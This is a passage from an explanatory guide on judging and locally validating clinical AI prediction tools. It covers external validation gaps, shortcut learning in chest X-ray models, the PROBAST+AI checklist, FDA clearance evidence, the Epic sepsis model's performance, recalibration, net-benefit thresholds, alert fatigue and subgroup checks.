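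A test can be free of data leakage and still overstate a model's accuracy. If a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, a model trained there may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Testing it on other patients from the same hospital won't reveal this, because the sickest of them are also X-rayed on the portable machine.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care from routine records. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, though the share rose from 2 of 28 studies in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022.

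The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals, which means the model put about four more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order. The changes varied widely. Nearly half the results fell by more than 0.05, and the worst fell by 0.391, while the best rose by 0.140.

Part of the average drop may be due to chance. When a study had tested several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues used the one that performed best in internal validation, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to do worse when tested again. The findings also come from a narrow range of data. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU or both, which are public American datasets, and 36 used no other data. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reuse of public data as a reason to be wary of any single pooled AUROC for sepsis models.

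The comparison group can also make a test too easy. An early version of the review by Wynants and colleagues lists a model for detecting COVID-19 on scans that had an AUROC of 0.996 in its external test. That test used patients with the disease from China and people without it from the United States. A model could score that well by telling the two countries' scanners apart, without detecting the disease.

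Even when the patients are suitable, researchers often balance a test set so that half of them are ill, which distorts the positive predictive value (PPV). The tool in the first section's example had a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of about 30% on a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate. In a balanced test set, the same tool would have a PPV of 89%.

Results for an early-warning tool also depend on which hours of a patient's stay the study covers. Researchers sometimes test a sepsis model only on the last few hours before sepsis begins, when patients may already look ill. On a ward the software runs all day, so it can also raise false alarms during hours that such a test leaves out.

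### Too few events and missing records

The number of patients who have the outcome usually matters more than the total number of patients. The early version of the review by Wynants and colleagues included a COVID-19 model that used two blood measurements to identify severe disease in children. Its developers reported a perfect score, but they tested the model on the same 105 children they had used to build it. Only eight of those children were severely ill, and it isn't hard to find a rule that fits eight cases.

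Small numbers also make a well-run test imprecise. If a tool catches 16 of 20 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval is about 74% to 85%. Readers can't tell these results apart if a brochure prints only "80%". A 2026 review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, notes that small brain-imaging studies in psychiatry have reported accuracies as high as 95%, while large studies of the same diagnostic question get 60–65%.

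Missing data cause a different problem. Doctors tend to order a blood lactate test for patients they are worried about. If researchers drop everyone without a result, they test the model on a sicker group than it will be used on. If they enter zero instead, the model may learn that a missing result means a healthy patient, which stops being true at a hospital that tests everybody. Of the 84 externally validated studies in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 40 filled gaps with simple values such as zero or the patient's last result, and 22 did not report how they handled missing data.

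Some early COVID-19 studies left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and by the end of the study 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still on the ward. Leaving out the 50 gives a death rate of 20%. If five of them later die, the true rate is 15%, and a model built on the smaller group will predict risks that are too high.

### What a good AUROC can hide

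Of those 84 intensive care studies, 82 reported an AUROC but only 45 reported the PPV. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate.

Another model in the Wynants review, for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia, had a respectable AUROC of 0.85 in an external test but a calibration slope of 0.56. The slope is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, and below 1 when they are too extreme. If the calibration is otherwise correct, a slope of 0.56 means that patients with a predicted probability of 90% have a true probability of about 77%, and those with a predicted 10% have about 23%. A doctor who rules out pneumonia at a predicted 10% would be wrong more than twice as often as expected.

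Selective reporting is harder to detect because the evidence for it is left out of the paper. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 100 patients. The best version will score about 87% by chance, or somewhat less if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. A paper that reports only that version will overstate its accuracy by several points, even if every statement in the paper is true. The same thing happens when researchers wait until they have seen the results to choose the outcome or cut-off that makes the model look best. The best protection is a protocol, dated before the test, that names the model version, outcome and main measure. Without one, a reader can check whether the methods section mentions analyses that are missing from the results.

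### Going through a study with PROBAST+AI

Moons and colleagues turned faults like these into the 34 questions of PROBAST+AI, 16 about how the developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The questions fall into four domains, and the first three domains have the same questions for building and testing. PROBAST+AI updates the 2019 version that Wynants and colleagues used.

The reader first writes down the purpose of the assessment, including the patients, setting and intended use, and notes whether the study built a model, tested one or both. The table shows how the questions might apply to a study of the previous section's X-ray tool, which moves films with a suspected collapsed lung up the reading list.

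| Domain | What the questions cover | A fault in a study of the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources (3 questions) | Suitable data and study design; exclusions that leave a representative group | The researchers threw out blurred films, which emergency departments produce every night |
| Predictors (4 questions) | Inputs defined, measured and prepared alike for everyone, without knowledge of the outcome, and available when the tool will run | Many films date from after treatment and show the drain that doctors put in for a collapsed lung |
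| Outcome (4 questions) | A suitable definition, applied alike to everyone and without knowledge of the predictors; a sensible interval between predictors and outcome | Some patients had a CT scan to settle the diagnosis, others only one radiologist's opinion |
| Analysis (5 questions on building, 7 on testing) | Sample size, missing data, overfitting and leakage; for tests, also calibration and the balance of benefit and harm | Two films of the same patient sit on opposite sides of the split |

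The reader answers each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", or "no information" if the paper doesn't say, then rates each domain as low, high or unclear. The rating expresses concern about quality for model building and the risk of bias in the performance figures for testing. These can differ, because a careful external test can give a trustworthy estimate of how poorly a badly built model performs.

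The first three domains also get a rating for applicability, meaning how well the study matches the reader's purpose. Even a flawless study in a children's hospital would raise high concern about applicability, because the X-ray tool is for adults.

A single "no" is a warning, but it doesn't automatically put a domain at high risk. Not all reviewers follow that advice. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, gave a high-risk rating for one "no" or "probably no". *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, also from 2026, kept the older PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed predate the new questions, and a full rating would mostly have measured what the papers left out. So the share of studies at "high risk of bias" may not be comparable between reviews.

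PROBAST+AI is easy to confuse with TRIPOD+AI, which has some of the same authors. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what a paper on a prediction model should report. A paper that says "we assigned scans to the training and test sets at random, so some patients appear in both" has reported its split clearly, as TRIPOD+AI intends, but has a serious fault under PROBAST+AI. If the paper doesn't describe the split, a reviewer using PROBAST+AI can't tell whether the fault is there and can only record "no information". *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) offers a way to score how completely a paper reports its work. A high score means the paper gives readers enough information to judge the study, which may still be poor.

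*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), a scoping review, found 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI, 88% aimed mainly at research. Only 15.9% covered clinical measures such as predictive values or calibration. Only 11.4% met the reviewers' standard for rigour, which required both testing on independent external data and attention to study design.

Those figures make the frameworks look a little worse than they are. Most of the 46 are reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should include and often leave the choice of test to researchers. The reviewers also counted some odd items as frameworks, including a primer on AI in dermatology. Still, a hospital that picks a checklist at random will probably get one written for researchers.

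### What regulatory clearance shows

The published evidence for a tool still needs reading even if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing in people.

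FDA clearance means that the agency accepted the product for a stated use and found it about as safe and effective as an existing one. A cleared product may still not improve patients' outcomes or work on a particular hospital's scanners.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 668 of them through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA's public documents described the type of study for only 368 devices (53.3%), and six of those studies were randomised trials. The documents gave a sample size for 323 devices, and the median was 300. Of the 305 devices with information on how the data were collected, 252 relied on retrospective data alone. An earlier count found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorisations (43%), according to AuntMinnie's 2024 article *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation,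 study finds*.

In August 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reported a much lower figure. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that they could link only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

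These counts don't contradict each other, because they use different standards of evidence. A retrospective test on 300 scans qualifies as clinical validation in the earlier research but not as evidence in the search for patient outcomes. The figure of three is probably somewhat low. The team found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and publications through automated searches, so it could have missed trials that nobody had linked to a device. It would be unreasonable to demand a mortality trial for software that only measures the size of an organ, but the lack of outcome data matters much more for a tool that sets the order in which a radiologist reads films.

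Weak evidence at clearance may also predict later problems. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 authorised devices and found that those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This is only an association, since careless manufacturers may both skip studies and make faulty products, but a hospital has reason to avoid such devices either way.

### Retrospective studies as a first filter

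Retrospective studies can be defended as a first filter, though not as final proof that a tool works. They are quick and cheap and put no patient at risk, and a tool that can't find collapsed lungs in old X-rays is unlikely to find them in new ones. Without this filter, teams would end up running trials of hopeless products. Rockenschaub and colleagues criticize the literature but still call retrospective external validation "a crucial step".

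This is right, but the filter is much better at rejecting tools than at approving them. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, give examples of tools that looked good on stored data and then disappointed. Google's system for diabetic eye disease was highly accurate on old images, but the conditions for taking photographs and the pace of work in real clinics made it less usable. Old records could not have revealed the problem with the photographs, because only images that had come out well enough were kept. Software that marks growths during colonoscopy, which Xu and colleagues count among the field's successes, had improved detection in earlier tests, but a randomised trial in community practice found no gain in detecting clinically important growths.

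A hospital that uses published results to filter out tools also has to appraise the studies before it compares their figures, because the schizophrenia model with 97.5% accuracy would pass almost any threshold it might set. For the X-ray tool, the team could look for an external study at low risk of bias and drop the tool if its sensitivity in that study is clearly below the 95% that the safety case requires. If no such study exists, which is quite likely, the hospital can ask the developer to pay for one or test the tool on its own films.

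## Testing the tool on local patients and setting its threshold

A tool that did well in a sound external study can still do badly at the next hospital, where the patients, machines and doctors' habits differ. For a local validation, the team first fixes the software version and the definition of the outcome. It then runs the tool on every eligible patient from a recent period, including nights and weekends, and compares the output with what happened to those patients. After that, it chooses the score at which the tool will raise a flag. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without local validation.

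### Three kinds of distribution shift

A prediction model learns from past patients how their data, X, relate to an outcome, Y. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) define distribution shift as a change in P(X, Y), or how often each combination of data and outcome occurs. They distinguish three kinds of shift.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while patients with the same inputs keep the same risk. A hospital that opens a geriatric unit will use its tool on far more 85-year-olds than the developers' data contained. Their risk is the same as that of other 85-year-olds with the same test results, but the tool was trained on few such patients. New equipment can have a similar effect on images. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, found that modest changes in the brightness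 of skin photographs cut a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 59% to 47%, although the melanomas were the same.

Prior shift is a change in how common a condition is, P(Y), without a change in how it looks in those who have it. For example, pneumonia becomes more common every winter. Prior shift can have a very large effect on predicted risks. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. If nothing else differed, an X-ray that should get a predicted risk of 50% at Mount Sinai should get about 2% at the NIH.

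Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X. For example, if a hospital adopts a drug that halves deaths from pneumonia, patients with the same age, oxygen level and blood count as earlier patients will have a lower risk of dying. A model trained on the earlier patients will overestimate their risk.

A new hospital can bring all three kinds at once, and the software goes on producing scores with no sign that anything is wrong.

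### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, an image model relies on marks of the hospital or the treatment instead of signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure was higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from the NIH, and the network could rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

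A second network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH films, partly from the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. Scoring each film only by its hospital's pneumonia rate produced an AUROC of 0.861.

To check this explanation, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital. When the cases were split equally, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third site, in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC was 0.899 at the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

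Treatment can also leave visible signs on a film, and a chest drain can be easier to see than the collapsed lung it treats. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model for collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. When they tested a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812). They also doubted some of the drain labels, which came from software. They checked five of the films themselves, and three that the software had labelled "no drain" did show one.

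The X-ray tool from the earlier sections could pass local validation by relying on this shortcut. Suppose the hospital collects 200 films with a collapsed lung, about seven weeks' worth, and 150 of them show a drain. The tool flags all 150 and 40 of the other 50. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, exactly what the safety case requires, but its sensitivity is only 80% in untreated patients, who most need to move up the reading list. The hospital can avoid this mistake by testing the tool on films taken before treatment.

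An external study might have missed the problem, because other hospitals also use drains. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly warns that shortcuts in COVID-19 models could work on both internal and external test data.

Someone should also look through the images. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues then discovered, only by looking through the images, that the two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

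### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Models that use patient records can take shortcuts too. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product whose poor results several of the reviews cite. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

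Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

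In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic labelled its data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which sepsis cases doctors would recognise, and when. It also used antibiotics as an input. In a later Michigan test that used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

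Epic disputed the 2021 result. As Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It also said their threshold was low enough to suit a rapid response team, which wants to check many patients, but too low for attending doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

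The objection to the threshold is fair about the number of alerts, but it can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The 183 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so flagging them could have helped them. But the model flagged 6,971 stays in all, and staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of the 183.

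Performance also varied a good deal between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

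*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined those nine hospitals with two Michigan studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below Epic's range. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and chance could explain almost none of that variation, so a hospital cannot assume it will get 0.65. Epic's figures were also too high for its readmission and end-of-life models, but its general deterioration score performed about as well as Epic reported (0.79 pooled, 0.80 from Epic).

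In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replies that the studies mostly tested first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients. That is true, but by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### Version 2 and its alert burden

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems that had all tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites and was lower at each one.

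To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on Epic's 100-point scale. The table shows the results calculated for a hypothetical 10,000 encounters at each site.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | Specificity | Cases caught | False alarms | False alarms per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
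| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 108 | 393 | 3.6 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 210 | 579 | 2.8 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 384 | 1,123 | 2.9 |
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 246 | 1,630 | 6.6 |

At MetroHealth, 180 of the 10,000 patients have sepsis, and the tool catches 60% of them, or 108. It wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,820, or 393. At Michigan, it catches 246 of the 410 patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 17% of the other 9,590, or 1,630.

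MetroHealth and Michigan each had about 270 encounters a day during the study. At these thresholds, MetroHealth's staff would have to assess about 13 flagged patients a day, three of them with sepsis, and Michigan's staff about 51, seven of them with sepsis. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have had fewer alerts, but the tool would have caught less than 60% of sepsis cases.

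The 60% figure somewhat overstates how many sepsis cases the tool catches. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the tool caught about 42% of cases there.

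Another sepsis model, Duke University's Sepsis Watch, transferred well to new hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

This comparison with Epic's hospital-wide results is slightly unfair, because sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments, where patients range from the nearly well to the very ill. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report that version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Sepsis Watch also produced many false alarms, with a PPV of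 only about 18% to 25% when averaged over the possible levels of sensitivity.

### What counts as a correct alert

The table counts each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where version 2 was running without showing staff its scores.

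In the per-patient analysis, the researchers used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one. In the per-prediction analysis, they checked at each hour of the stay whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

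Suppose the tool flags a patient on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday afternoon, and sepsis begins on Wednesday evening. The per-patient analysis counts one correct flag and ignores Monday's and Tuesday's, while the per-prediction analysis counts those two as false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the tool had less time to flag them wrongly.

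The 0.62 may be unusually low. Tufts used the model without tuning it, while Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over the same eight-hour window from a version trained on their own patients. The hour-by-hour method is also strict because it compares patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, but this method gives no credit for scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been there for days.

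Hospitals often mute further alerts for a time after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, which is close to chance. For example, a false alert at 10 a.m. would mute the tool until 6 p.m., so staff would get no warning that afternoon if sepsis began at 5 p.m. However, the simulation also muted the tool after useful alerts, and a doctor who has already responded to one may not need another.

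Whether to count per patient or per prediction depends on how the tool will be used. If the first flag puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-patient figures are close to what staff will experience. If every flag interrupts someone, the per-prediction figures are more realistic.

The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. As before, average PPV is the average over levels of sensitivity.

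| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 24% |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 16% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 11% |

The tool's AUROC is highest when sepsis is defined by SEP-1, while its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. A hospital that buys the tool to improve its SEP-1 results should therefore test it against SEP-1, even though Epic trained the model on Sepsis-3.

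Another weakness of Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, is that it counts only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the tool flags a sepsis case that nobody treats, the flag counts as a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which can help make the patient count as a sepsis case. The team can check for both problems by having doctors review a sample of charts without seeing the tool's scores.

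It should also repeat the test that version 1 did poorly on, using only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Version 2 held up well in the study by Wong and colleagues, where the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. They report no significant loss, and the average PPV rose, but the fall in AUROC looks substantial.

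### Recalibrating or refitting the model

If a tool ranks local patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, the hospital may be able to recalibrate it instead of rejecting it, by converting each predicted risk into a corrected one. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model meant for general practice that was tested at a Dutch teaching hospital. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but about 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as it predicted.

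Suppose that doubling everyone's odds of sepsis brings the average into line. A predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 2 to 9, which is 18%. A predicted 50% becomes 67%. If the predictions are also too extreme or too cautious, the hospital can correct the slope as well:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients. In the example, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 2. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle.

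Recalibration with a positive b leaves patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC and would not have fixed version 1 at Michigan. It works well for prior shift, where the only change is how common the condition is. Covariate shift sometimes has a simpler remedy, such as better lighting for the photographs. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the hospital may have to refit the model, which means re-estimating each input's weight from local records.

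Refitting takes a lot of data. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for version 2, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. A small hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need three and a half years of records to meet Epic's recommendation, and the oldest might no longer reflect its current patients.

It isn't clear how much refitting helps. Version 2 did well at the four health systems that had tuned it, but Wong and colleagues did not run an untuned copy there for comparison. Tufts used an untuned copy, and its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls within the range of the four tuned sites. Kuhn and Buettner retrained their image models on images altered to simulate variations in how laboratories prepare and stain tissue, but this recovered at most 15% of the accuracy lost at a new hospital.

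After refitting a model, the hospital has to test it as a new model, on patients whose data did not go into the refit. The refitted model may also have learned new shortcuts from local habits. If the tool has already been influencing care, the data will include its effects. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* gives the example of patients who receive treatment because Sepsis Watch flagged them and then never develop sepsis, so their alerts look like false alarms in the records.

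### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

Wong and colleagues used a sensitivity of 60% to compare sites, and it need not suit any particular ward. Patel and colleagues advise each hospital to set its threshold by net benefit, which puts cases caught and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (cases caught ÷ patients) − (false alarms ÷ patients) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which the team would want to act. If the team is willing to assess ten patients to find one case, p is 10% and p ÷ (1 − p) is one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one case caught.

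For 10,000 encounters at Michigan, that gives 246 − 1,630 ÷ 9, or about 65. At MetroHealth it gives 108 − 393 ÷ 9, or about 64. The two are nearly equal because Michigan's extra cases make up for its extra false alarms. If the team is willing to assess at most five patients to find one case, four false alarms cancel out a case. MetroHealth's figure then falls to about 10 and Michigan's to about −162, so Michigan would be better off with no alerts than with alerts at that threshold.

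The team can use the same method to choose between the two thresholds on the hypothetical ward from the first section. The lower threshold gave 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and the higher gave 30 correct and 19 false. The lower threshold therefore catches ten more patients but adds 76 false alarms, or 7.6 for each extra patient. It is the better choice if the team would accept more than 7.6 false alarms to catch one more patient. That seems reasonable if an alarm means a two-minute check by a nurse, but not if it means a course of antibiotics.

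Epic was therefore right in 2021 that different users need different thresholds. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had a positive net benefit only when the threshold probability, p, was low, so it is better suited to prompting a quick check than to starting treatment.

The value of p is a judgement, and the team should agree on it before seeing the results. Epic's scores are not probabilities (a score of 14 does not mean a 14% risk), so the team cannot simply enter p as the threshold and has to find from local data which score gives the highest net benefit. It should then measure performance on a separate group of patients, because the best threshold in one group is partly due to chance.

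A more serious problem is that net benefit counts every case the tool flags, even if doctors are already treating the patient. In the 2021 Michigan figures, for example, version 1 flagged 843 stays with sepsis and 6,128 without. If nine false alarms cancel out one case, the 6,128 false alarms cancel out 681 cases, and the balance is 843 − 681, or 162. But if only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count, the balance is 183 − 681, or −498. A team can do both calculations if it records when treatment began.

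### Alert fatigue

Net benefit calculations also assume that staff act on every alert, so alert fatigue can change which threshold is better. On the hypothetical ward, the lower threshold catches 40 patients if staff respond to every alert. If months of false alarms lead them to respond to only 70%, it catches 28, fewer than the 30 that the higher threshold catches when they respond to every alert.

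Tuttle and colleagues think 24 false alerts for every true one would probably be unsustainable. This is plausible but untested, because staff at Tufts never saw the alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure how staff responded either.

When Wong and colleagues simulated muting repeated alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low. Muting can also hide later warnings, as it did in the Tufts simulation. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but it would have to test that rule like any other change.

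Wong and colleagues also suggest that a nurse at the bedside or a short team meeting could sort the flagged patients. This would spare doctors many of the false alarms, but other staff would have to check the patients instead. Michigan had about 51 flagged patients a day, so if nurses spent ten minutes checking each one, it would take them eight and a half hours a day in total.

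## Checking performance across groups of patients

A local validation usually gives one sensitivity for the whole hospital, and that average can hide poor performance in a particular group of patients. Suppose the X-ray tool finds 190 of 200 collapsed lungs, the 95% that its safety case requires, and 20 of the 200 patients are under 25. If all ten missed cases are among those 20, the tool finds only half of the collapsed lungs in patients under 25 and all of those in older patients.

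Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for this worst case:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share

A chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients. If all the missed cases were in women, sensitivity in women would be 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or about 66%. For a group making up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These figures are approximate because the calculation should use each group's share of patients who have the disease, not its share of all patients. The product may work equally well for everyone, but we can't tell from the average alone.

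### Why a tool can work worse for one group

A model may perform worse for a group of patients because its developers had too few examples from that group. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model had an AUROC of 0.853 in men and 0.798 in women on a dataset that was 65.6% male. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a training set of 4,221 White people and 15 Black people for software that outlines the heart on MRI scans. The median overlap with experts' outlines, where 1 is perfect, was 0.896 for White people and 0.846 for Black people. But in earlier work by the same researchers, White people had the worse results despite making up 75% of the training set, so the number of examples isn't the whole explanation.

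A biased outcome label is harder to spot. In the best-known case, US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, and less money was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

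*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that an ordinary audit would have passed this algorithm, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. The team has to check the label against another measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The 2019 finding comes from one algorithm at one academic centre, but the same problem can occur wherever a label records care instead of illness, as Sepsis-3 partly does.

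A model's inputs can also measure different things in different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These mostly reflect how often a patient sees doctors. A patient who rarely sees one may get a low score because their record is nearly empty.

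Finally, a disease may be more common in one group. In the Stanford X-ray collection used in *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 18.3% of Black patients' films showed an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of White patients'. Such a difference can arise without any error, and it can make even a faultless tool's results unequal across groups.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

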